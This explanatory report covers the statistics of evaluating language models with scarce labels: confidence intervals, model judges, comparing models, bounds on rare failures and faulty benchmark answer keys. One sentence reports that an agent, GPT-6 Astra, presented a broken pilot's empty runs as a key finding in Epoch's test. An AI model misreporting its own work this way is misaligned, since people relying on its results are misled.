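# Evaluating large language models with few labels or none

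## What is being measured, and what counts as a label

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns patterns from a large amount of text and then writes text in reply to a user. To evaluate one, testers give it a set of questions or tasks, decide which of its answers are right, and report the fraction that are. A question set that many testers use is called a benchmark. A model can produce thousands of answers in an afternoon, but when the questions are hard, deciding which answers are right takes a lot of time from someone who knows the subject.

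A label is a verdict that the testers treat as the truth about an item. It can be wrong, because experts and the people who write answer keys make mistakes. For now, we assume the labels are correct and the only problem is that there are few of them.

### A score is an estimate

Testers usually want to know how a model will do on a kind of question, not just on the particular questions in their test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the test questions as a random draw from a very large, unseen population of questions. The model's accuracy over that whole population, written θ (theta), can't be observed. Testers estimate it from the share of right answers among the n questions they have labelled, which would have been different with another draw. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for these calculations, complains that most evaluators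 still treat this share as an exact measurement and report it without an error bar.

The same number can also be used to answer a narrower question. *New Report*, a summary of guidance on evaluation statistics from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). They need different error bars because only the one for generalized accuracy includes the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy. Here θ is generalized accuracy.

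Someone still has to choose the population. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends that evaluators write down what they are measuring, and what they leave out, before running anything. This choice alone can change the score. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they removed a basic chart-making task because Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it is sensible in a test of what models cannot yet do, but it means the average describes only the remaining work rather than everything Epoch does.

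The rest of this report uses one example. A team has a model's answers to 5,000 different questions, randomly sampled from those its users ask. The answers are free text. Experts can tell which are right, but the team can afford only 200 expert grades. So n, the number of answers with human labels, is 200, and N, the number without them, is 4,800. The model's true accuracy is 80%, but the team does not know this. The team wants to know how good the model is, whether it is better than the previous model, and where it fails.

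### Answer keys and grades

A label can belong to a question or to an answer, and the difference shows up in the bill.

An answer key labels questions rather than model outputs, so the same key can grade any number of models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, has 14,042 questions with one correct option each. Chandrahas re-analysed a published table of nine models' MMLU scores. Those scores summarise 126,378 right-or-wrong verdicts, one for each model on each question, all made with the same 14,042 labels.

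A grade applies to one answer by one model, so the next model's answer needs its own grade. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives real freelance projects to AI agents, which are models that work through many steps using tools such as a browser or a drawing program. One project asks for a client's ring with a different stone, and another asks for an animated advertisement. Human evaluators then compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The professional's ring can be reused for comparison, but it can't serve as an answer key, because the next model will draw a different ring and somebody has to open the file and decide whether the client would have accepted it. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* added three newer models to the index, human evaluators had to judge their deliverables from scratch.

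Epoch's smaller test also needs new grades for each new model, although the rubric (the list of requirements that a grader ticks off) can be reused. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round in which six models each made one attempt at 11 tasks in five areas of work, which gave 66 pieces of work to grade. New models arrived within weeks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports another round, with new grades for their work.

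An answer key works only for questions with one right answer, or a short list of them. Arithmetic problems meet this condition. Programming tasks partly meet it, because anyone can rerun the same automatic tests on the next model's code, but the tests check only part of the job. A legal memo, a floor plan or a research design has countless acceptable versions. For such tasks, older automatic metrics instead count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, point out that these metrics often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity, while human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. RAND, the policy research organisation, describes the same choice between crude metrics and costly human evaluation for open-ended tasks.

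The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of pressure to test what a machine can score easily instead of what the evaluation is meant to measure. A team that replaces its users' questions with multiple-choice ones can label the answers easily, but it gets a precise estimate of a different θ from the one it wanted.

The other way to manage with few or no labels is to use a model judge, a language model that grades the answers of the model under test. Its verdicts are not labels, because nobody has grounds to treat them as true until they have been compared with human verdicts. The Network asks for this comparison on a representative sample whenever scoring is automated.

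In the running example, the team is collecting grades. Its 200 verdicts apply only to this model's answers, so they can't be used directly to score the model's successor.

### Three goals

The team's three questions sound like parts of a single inquiry, but they put different demands on the labels.

Answering "How good is it?" requires an absolute score. A team needs one when a decision depends on a threshold, such as whether to let the model reply to customers unsupervised. The score itself must then be accurate and meaningful. Hong and colleagues report that the two leading models met 65% of the rubric items on Epoch's tasks, but they consider work at that level a failure, which a manager would reject or send back if an employee had submitted it.

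"Is it better than the last one?" asks for a ranking. Miller argues that this is mostly what scores are good for, since a score on a given test seldom means much except beside other models' scores. A ranking can survive errors that ruin an absolute score. The Remote Labor Index supplies a striking case. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge and tuned its pass threshold until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, whose combined success rate was 3.3%. Then it ran the judge on two newer ones:

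| Model | Success rate, human evaluators | Success rate, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge's scores were two to three times too high, so they are useless as absolute scores. Their ranking was still close to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But the gap between the two newer models shrank from about two points to about one, and a little more distortion could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

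Ranking models is hard even though some errors cancel. In the MMLU table that Chandrahas re-analysed, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models could have been due to chance, after correcting for the number of comparisons involved in ranking nine models. Those gaps ran from 0.8 to 1.3 points, on a test of 14,042 questions. Three is an upper limit, because Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and question-by-question results would allow a more sensitive test. Still, a team with 200 grades should not expect to detect a one-point improvement. Grading both models on the same questions helps, because it cancels some of the chance variation in which questions are drawn, and the team can reuse any grades it kept for the old model's answers.

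An average score is little help in answering "Where does it fail?", which requires finding particular weaknesses. In an example from NIST's summary, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of problems from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same question, and more between questions, than results on the logic problems. So a model can score 83% mainly because it repeatedly fails certain questions, or mainly because it is unreliable on most of them, and a developer would fix these two problems quite differently. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full NIST publication, uses a statistical model to separate the two sources of variation.

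Looking for weaknesses also takes many labels. About 1,000 of the team's 5,000 answers are wrong, and grading 200 at random will find about 40 of them. Across ten topics, that is about 20 grades and four errors per topic, which is too few to say that the model is worse at one topic than another unless the difference is huge. But reading the 40 wrong answers can reveal problems that scores alone don't show. For example, in Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

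### Bias and variance

Estimates go wrong in two ways, and more data cures only one of them.

Imagine that the team could repeat its whole evaluation many times, with fresh questions each time. The estimates would scatter. Variance is the size of that scatter, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives it in the same units as the score. Bias is the distance between the average of all those estimates and the true θ. The two combine simply:

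average squared error = bias² + variance

The experts grade 200 random answers correctly, so their estimates average 80% over repeated evaluations and the bias is zero. The standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 points, so one evaluation might give 77% and the next 82%.

Now suppose a model judge grades all 5,000 answers and no expert grades any. The judge is too lenient, one of many biases found in real judges, and passes 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. It passes 3,800 of the 4,000 right answers and 400 of the 1,000 wrong ones. Its raw judge score, the share of answers it marks as right, is 4,200 out of 5,000, or 84%. The standard deviation is only about half a point, so repeating the exercise would nearly always give a score close to 84%, about four points above the true accuracy of 80%.

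If the team had started by using the judge to grade 200 answers, bias and scatter together would have produced a typical error of 4.8 points (the square root of the average squared error). With 5,000 answers the typical error would be 4.0 points, and with five million it would still be 4.0. Grading more answers reduces the scatter but not the bias, because the judge's average leniency stays the same. Experts grading 100 random answers would estimate accuracy as well as this judge could with any number of answers. A narrow error bar around the judge's 84% would be misleading because it reflects the scatter and leaves out the bias.

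Unlabelled data can still help to measure performance when combined with a few labels. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for estimating the performance of classifiers, programs that sort items into classes and attach a probability to each. With 20, 50 or 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the method's estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates made from the labelled items alone. Roughly, the method uses the scores that several classifiers give to the same items. If the items fall into clumps, the unlabelled data show where the clumps are, and the few labels help to match them to classes.

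The gain depends on the clumps matching the classes. In the theoretical analysis, the part of the error that comes from locating the clumps falls with the square root of the number of unlabelled items, but the analysis assumes two equal, bell-shaped clouds, one for each class. The method also did well in experiments on real data without this shape, which is good evidence that it tolerates some mismatch. If the scores clumped by something else, such as text length, a million more unlabelled items would locate the wrong clumps very precisely. The resulting error would again be bias, and the unlabelled items could not reveal it.

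### Four routes from 5,000 answers to an estimate

The team can rely only on its 200 expert grades, have a judge do the grading, use the expert grades to correct the judge, or try to evaluate the model without grading its answers. Each option saves some work but requires an assumption. Without expert grades, the team has nothing of its own to check that assumption against.

| Route | What the team does | What it must assume |
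|---|---|---|
| Label fewer items well | Experts grade 200 answers, and the score comes from those alone | The experts are right, and chance picked the answers, with odds that the team knows |
| Use a judge | A model judge grades all 5,000 | For an absolute score: the wrong answers it passes balance the right ones it fails. For a ranking: it errs at about the same rates on every model |
| Correct the judge | The judge grades all 5,000, experts grade 200 of the same answers, and the team uses the disagreements to adjust the judge's score | The experts are right, and the judge errs on the 200 as it does on the rest |
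| Use no labels | The team measures something else, such as the model's confidence, its agreement with other models, or how well it predicts text | The link between that measurement and being right, which someone established elsewhere, holds for this model on these questions |

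## How much a small labelled test set can show

Suppose the team relies only on its 200 expert grades, and the experts mark 160 of the answers as right. The estimated accuracy is 80%, but a different sample of 200 answers could have given a different estimate, which limits what the team can conclude.

### The error bar on 200 labels

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A randomly drawn answer scores 1 with probability θ, so the average score is θ. A right answer is 1 − θ above that average and a wrong one is θ below it, which makes the variance of a single answer

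θ(1 − θ)² + (1 − θ)θ² = θ(1 − θ)

The variances of n independent answers add up to nθ(1 − θ). Dividing the total by n to get a score divides the variance by n². The standard deviation of the score, which statisticians call its standard error, is therefore

standard error = √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

The team doesn't know θ, so it uses its estimate of 80%, which again gives a standard error of 2.8 points. By the central limit theorem, scores from many repeated evaluations would roughly follow a bell curve, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. This gives the usual 95% confidence interval of 80% ± 5.5 points, or 74.5% to 85.5%.

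Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many grades. The team would need 800 grades for a margin of ±2.8 points and about 6,100 for ±1 point. The formula does not include the number of ungraded answers, so 200 random grades give an equally precise estimate of θ whether the team has 5,000 answers or five million.

The margin of error grows quickly when the team divides its labels among topics. With 20 topics and ten labels each, the margin for one topic is about ±25 points. Even if the model were exactly 80% accurate on every topic, about two of the 20 would score ten out of ten by luck, and about two would score six or lower. The team could easily mistake these chance differences for the model's strengths and weaknesses. Measuring every topic as precisely as the overall score would take 200 labels per topic, or 4,000 in all. A small test set can include a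 few questions on every topic, but it can only measure average accuracy.

Published benchmarks have the same problem. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares new models on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks across 11 domains, from chip design to law. That averages about 19 tasks per domain, so a model that passes half the tasks in one domain has a margin of error of about ±22 points there. Kan and colleagues call GPT-6.2 Astra the overall leader but bad at software engineering. With 19 pass-or-fail tasks, only a very large gap in scores would support a claim like the one about software engineering.

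### Comparing two models

The team also wants to know whether the new model is better than its predecessor. Suppose the old model's true accuracy is 80% and the new model's is 83%. How many labels would the team need to detect the difference?

By convention, testers call a difference real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good. They also want a good chance of finding a difference that exists. This chance is the power of the test, and the usual target is 80%. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. If V is the variance of the difference on a single question and d is the true difference, then

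n = 2.80² × V / d²

If each model answers a separate random set of questions, the two variances add, so V = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.301. With d = 0.03, n is about 2,600 questions per model, or more than 5,000 grades in total.

The team needs far fewer questions if it gives both models the same ones. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, contributes a difference of zero, so only disagreements add variance. If the models differ in correctness on 12% of questions (the new model alone is right on 7.5% and the old one alone on 4.5%), then V = 0.12 − 0.03² = 0.119, and about 1,040 questions are enough. Using slightly different assumptions, Miller gets a similar figure of 969 questions for a 3-point difference, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

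Pairing helps only as far as the models succeed and fail on the same questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 30% of questions and pairing would gain nothing. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this over more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. At 80% accuracy that variance is 0.16, which raises the number of questions needed to about 1,400. The 12% in this example suits two closely related models, such as successive versions of the same model.

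With 200 shared questions and 12% disagreement, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. It would detect a real 3-point improvement less than a quarter of the time. Failing to find a difference would therefore be very weak evidence that there isn't one.

When a new model comes out, people discuss score gaps of a few points. Jason Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, checked 64 differences between published scores of models from around 2024 and found that 23% were no larger than the noise or close to it. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, none of the three differences was clearly real, although one was 5.7 points.

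### When the usual interval fails

The formula for the interval above uses the estimated accuracy in place of the true one, so a lucky score also shrinks the error bar. This matters most when n is small. If a model gets 20 out of 20, its estimated accuracy is 100% and the estimated variance is zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, which is more certainty than 20 questions can justify.

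*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for real results on two small tests. One test had 20 questions, in which models spelled out words using 26 tools that each typed one letter, and the other had 15 competition mathematics problems. On both tests, some intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%.

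To find out how often the intervals are wrong, they simulated test results for which the true accuracy, θ, was known. They drew 100 values of θ at random between 0 and 1, and for each value they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 data sets in total. They then computed intervals by several methods and counted the share that contained the true θ, known as coverage. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. The usual interval had 92.5% at 100 questions, so it missed the true θ one and a half times as often as it should, and it did worse on smaller sets.

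That average includes accuracies near 0% and 100%, where the approximation is worst. With the team's 200 labels and a true accuracy of 80%, coverage is about 94%, which is nearly right. For one of its ten-label topics, coverage is about 89%. The overall interval is therefore fine for most purposes, but the topic intervals are too wide to be useful and still miss the true accuracy too often.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, fixes most of this with one change. Instead of calculating a standard error from the estimate, it goes through the possible values of θ and asks whether each could plausibly have produced the observed score, using the standard error for that value. It keeps every θ for which

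(estimate − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ) / n

Take the 20 out of 20 again. If the true accuracy were 80%, the standard error would be 8.9 points, and a perfect score would be 2.2 standard errors away, so 80% is out. At 84% a perfect score is just within 1.96 standard errors, so 84% stays in. Solving the inequality for θ gives both ends of the interval directly:

(estimate + z²/2n ± z√(estimate × (1 − estimate)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

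| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 right out of 10 | 55% to 105% | 49% to 94% |
| 20 right out of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 160 right out of 200 | 74.5% to 85.5% | 73.9% to 85.0% |

A Bayesian interval does about as well. It starts with a prior, a description of what one believes about θ before seeing any results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After the test, the updated beliefs follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 99.9%. The prior can be criticised as arbitrary, so Bowyer and colleagues tested it by simulating models that mostly had high or low accuracy while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals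 were too wide on the smallest sets, which is safer than being too narrow, and improved quickly with more data.

Bootstrapping does not help. It estimates the scatter by drawing new samples from the existing results, but any sample drawn from 20 right answers is also 20 right answers, so the interval again has zero width. In the simulations, bootstrap intervals performed about as badly as the usual ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against them for small tests, after separate simulations on correcting model judges.

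Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual confidence interval works for test sets with thousands of questions. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the better methods take a line or two of code.

### Rare failures

Safety testers often want to know about failures that should almost never happen, such as giving a user instructions for a weapon. Suppose the experts check the 200 answers for such failures and find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 200 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1.5%. So the team can rule out only failure rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. If there are no failures in n answers, the limit is close to 3/n for any reasonably large n, so statisticians call this the rule of three.

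A rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 failures in every million answers. If the true rate were one in a thousand, a test of 200 answers would find no failures 82% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 answers without a failure, and showing that it is below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. If one of the 200 answers is a failure, the upper limit rises from 1.5% to about 2.35%.

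Improvements are even harder to demonstrate. Suppose a developer cuts a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Showing this with 80% power takes about 4,700 labelled answers from each version, by the formula for comparing models. With 200 answers from each, the developer would expect two failures before the change and one after.

For a fixed number of labels, the relative uncertainty in the measured error rate grows as models get better. With 200 labels and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is about 14% of the error rate. At an error rate of 2%, it is about half of the error rate. A related limit applies to miscalibration, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Jason Wang proves that no method can detect this gap when the number of labels times the error rate falls below about one.

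The bound also applies only to the kind of question the team sampled. If ordinary users rarely ask for anything dangerous, most of the 200 trials gave the model no opportunity to fail. An attacker can try thousands of phrasings and reuse any that works, so a low failure rate on ordinary questions offers little protection against attacks. Testers can instead search for failures deliberately. A search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't provide a failure rate, because the odds of picking each question are unknown. A report on a test that found no failures should therefore give the number of trials, where they came from and the upper limit on the failure rate.

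### Fewer independent labels than it seems

The calculations so far assume independent questions and a single planned comparison. Real tests often violate both assumptions, which makes the error bars too narrow.

Questions often come in clusters. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage gets many of them wrong. Miller's correction adds a term to the variance for every pair of questions in the same cluster. The term is the product of the two scores' deviations from the average score. If the questions in a cluster tend to go right or wrong together, these products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which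 has 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H.

Our team could make this mistake too. If it had sampled 50 users and graded four answers for each, with a correlation of 0.3 between the grades for one user, the margin would be ±7.6 points instead of ±5.5. The 200 grades would give about as much information as 105 independent ones. Miller's correction also works only with a fair number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that with little data even the corrected intervals were too narrow. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters explicitly had the right coverage.

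Running the model again on the same questions also adds verdicts but little information. Repeated runs reduce the scatter from the model's varying answers, but not the scatter from the choice of questions. Sida Wang's results are consistent with each source contributing about half of the variance of a single model's score. If so, ten runs of the team's 200 questions would narrow the margin from ±5.5 to ±4.1 points, and no number of runs could take it below ±3.9. Treating all 2,000 answers as independent would give ±1.8, which is far too narrow.

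Some testers also err by reporting only how much the score varied between runs, which gives an error bar for benchmark accuracy, not for generalized accuracy. Miller advises against setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its word choice) to zero, because this changes the model being measured and can increase the differences between questions.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing models. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness in their answers usually affects the comparison more than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance if testers compare only their overall scores. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to 2 to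 4. A computer can grade every run of a programming problem at little cost, but our team pays for each grade, which makes repeated runs poor value. Using 200 grades on ten runs of 20 questions would give a margin of error of ±13 points on a model's accuracy, more than twice the margin from 200 different questions.

The score also depends on other choices, such as the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that this variation does not shrink as the number of questions grows. If the prompt is fixed, a larger test therefore narrows the interval without accounting for this variation, and the interval's coverage gets worse. Messing found that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*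 (2026). If the team's standard error were 50% too small, its ±5.5 points should be ±11.

Many comparisons produce false findings even when every interval is correct. If the team tests each of its 20 topics for a difference from the old model, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. That makes each interval about one and a half times as wide, and the topic intervals were already too wide to use.

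Choosing the version with the highest test score also tends to overstate accuracy. If ten versions of a prompt are all exactly 80% accurate and each is tested on its own 200 questions, the highest score will be just over 84% on average. The extra four points are due to chance, so a developer needs newly labelled questions to estimate the chosen version's accuracy.

### Test sizes in 2026

Many current benchmarks are no larger than the team's test. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks in its Intelligence Index and lists their sizes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The last column of the table below gives the 95% margin of error for a model that scores 50% in a single run. Extra runs narrow this margin somewhat.

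| Benchmark | Questions or tasks | Runs | Margin, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (science problems) | 40 | 5 | ±15 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 66 | 3 | ±12 points |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 100 | 5 | ±10 points |
| HLE-Diamond (reasoning and knowledge) | 1,000 | 1 | ±3 points |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 (knowledge) | 3,000 | 1 | ±2 points |

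Benchmarks with fewer than 150 tasks make up 70% of the index's weight. Combining them cancels some of the noise in the overall score, but not in the separate scores that people quote. The 91 office tasks in AA-Briefcase, another of the nine, belong to four simulated projects, so they may also be far from independent.

Error bars on published charts can be narrower than a 95% interval. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and draws bars of one standard error on each side. These bars cover the true value only about 68% of the time, so a reader who wants a 95% interval must roughly double their length.

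When models pass some tasks and fail others, the ordinary statistics apply however hard the tasks are, so 66 hard tasks give as wide a confidence interval as 66 easy ones with the same pass rate. One defence of tiny benchmarks is that their tasks are too hard to pass by luck. Sida Wang partly agrees, because nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. But a success is that informative only when it was very unlikely beforehand. Wang suggests getting more information from each task than a pass or fail, as a human interviewer does by looking at how a candidate reached the answer.

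## Why good labels for capable models are scarce

The calculations so far treat every label as correct, so the only problem is how many the team can afford. With capable models, a bigger budget helps less than this assumption implies, because few people can judge the answers, and those people make mistakes and disagree with one another. The questions also become less useful as models memorise them or improve enough to find them too easy.

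### The price of an expert

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred academic subjects, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built to be too hard for the best models of early 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports prizes of $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000, or $200 per public question. This understates the real cost, because most questions earned their writers co-authorship but no money. According to the journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), nearly 1,000 experts made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that models would fail. About 13,000 attempts succeeded, and reviewers with graduate degrees then had to narrow these down.

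*ATLAS* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a similar effort for about 800 science problems. An expert with at least doctoral training writes each problem. Strong models then attempt it ten times, and if they solve it more than 40% of the time, the expert has to make it harder or discard it. Three anonymous reviewers in the same field check each remaining problem, and a senior reviewer settles their disagreements.

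Checking a label can take as long as writing it. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A second mathematician who checks the answer by solving the problem again would need about as long.

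Suppose the team's experts charge $100 an hour and need 20 minutes per answer. The 200 grades would cost about $6,700, and the 6,100 grades needed for a margin of ±1 point would cost about $200,000. If each answer took three hours, even 200 grades would cost $60,000, and the team would need new grades for the next model.

The obvious way to save time is to hurry the reviewers. HLE's organisers limited them to about five minutes per question, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they did not require a full check of accuracy.

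### Wrong answer keys

The Decoder's headline comes from FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used AI analysis and human reviewers to compare HLE's chemistry and biology answers with published research, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. Phan and colleagues later reported expert disagreement rates of 15.4% for the whole set and about 18% for a subset centred on biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% with only one reviewer per question, so the dispute with FutureHouse is largely about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

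Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, several models attempted it repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions as released, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. This does not mean that most of the keys were wrong, since some repairs changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. The effect on scores, measured on the questions without images, is more informative:

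| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

Scores rose by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. For most of the models, the gain on the full set was about 26% as large, which implies that about a quarter of the questions had faulty wording or a faulty answer. The models' ranking stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. Because models helped with the audit, some corrected answers may be biased towards those that models tend to give, which would exaggerate the gains.

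Expensive questions can also have errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in June 2026 Epoch AI announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of them. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined MedCalc, whose 1,047 test questions ask for medical calculations about patients. Five copies of an AI auditor flagged 279 of the labels (26.6%) as likely errors. Some of the questions had no answer, so a model would have been right to decline them. Physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they reviewed, but that is a small sample. Even if those cases were chosen at random, the Wilson interval for the share of flags that are correct runs from 65% to 100%.

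Selecting questions that models fail helps explain these high error rates. HLE sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and no model ever matched one. All 2,100 of those questions would pass this filter and make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers, about five times the original error rate.

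Auditors can't afford to recheck every key, so they look for the most suspicious ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, do this from the pattern of models' answers alone. They gave 20,986 questions from seven test sets to 114 models and fitted a curve to each question that remained after they removed uninformative ones:

chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) × σ(a(s − b))

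Here s is the model's ability and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The question's difficulty b sets where the curve rises, and a sets how steeply. Very weak models match the key at rate c, and arbitrarily strong ones at rate d. If the key is right, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the question if the second fit is better. On a flagged question, stronger models are usually less likely to match the key.

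They flagged 874 questions this way. To test the method, they had GPT-5.4 weigh assessments of each question from several strong models. It classed 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, against 3% of the others. By those figures, 6% to 7% of all the questions are faulty, and the method misses roughly two in five of the faulty ones. Many of the errors were copied from older tests, because test builders often reuse questions. A mistake in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappears in sets that borrow from it.

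An answer key may still be right when most models disagree with it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audited cybersecurity test sets by flagging each question on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An automated verifier then checked the flagged questions and found the key wrong in 23.8% of them and right in 65.4%. Replacing every flagged key with the models' most common answer would therefore have added far more errors than it removed.

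### What 5% wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong keys. A perfect model gives the right answer every time, and the testers mark it wrong on those 50, so it scores 95%. In general,

score = 0.95 × (accuracy on the sound questions) + 0.05 × (rate of matching the wrong keys)

| Model | Accuracy on sound questions | Matches wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
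| Perfect model | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Model A | 99% | 0% | 94.1% |
| Model B | 98% | 40% | 95.1% |

Model B comes first even though it is the least accurate of the three. A 40% matching rate is realistic, since Land and Bikel found a typical rate of 38% among reward models, which are models trained to score other models' replies by how much people would like them. A model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it, by guessing, or by having seen the key.

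If 5% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, any model with at least 98% accuracy on the sound questions scores at least 93.1% overall. Between two such models, the sound questions can account for a score difference of at most 1.9 points, while the faulty ones can account for up to 5. A larger test with the same share of wrong keys would have a smaller sampling error but the same bias. Land and Bikel cite Gema and colleagues' finding that MMLU has enough errors to change how models rank.

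### Answers with more than one reasonable grade

Some disputed answer keys are hard to call right or wrong. One HLE question asked for the expected acceptance rate in speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, if both were the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. Clearer wording could have prevented this dispute. Among the engineering and humanities questions that failed their first check, the auditors classed roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers as uncertain.

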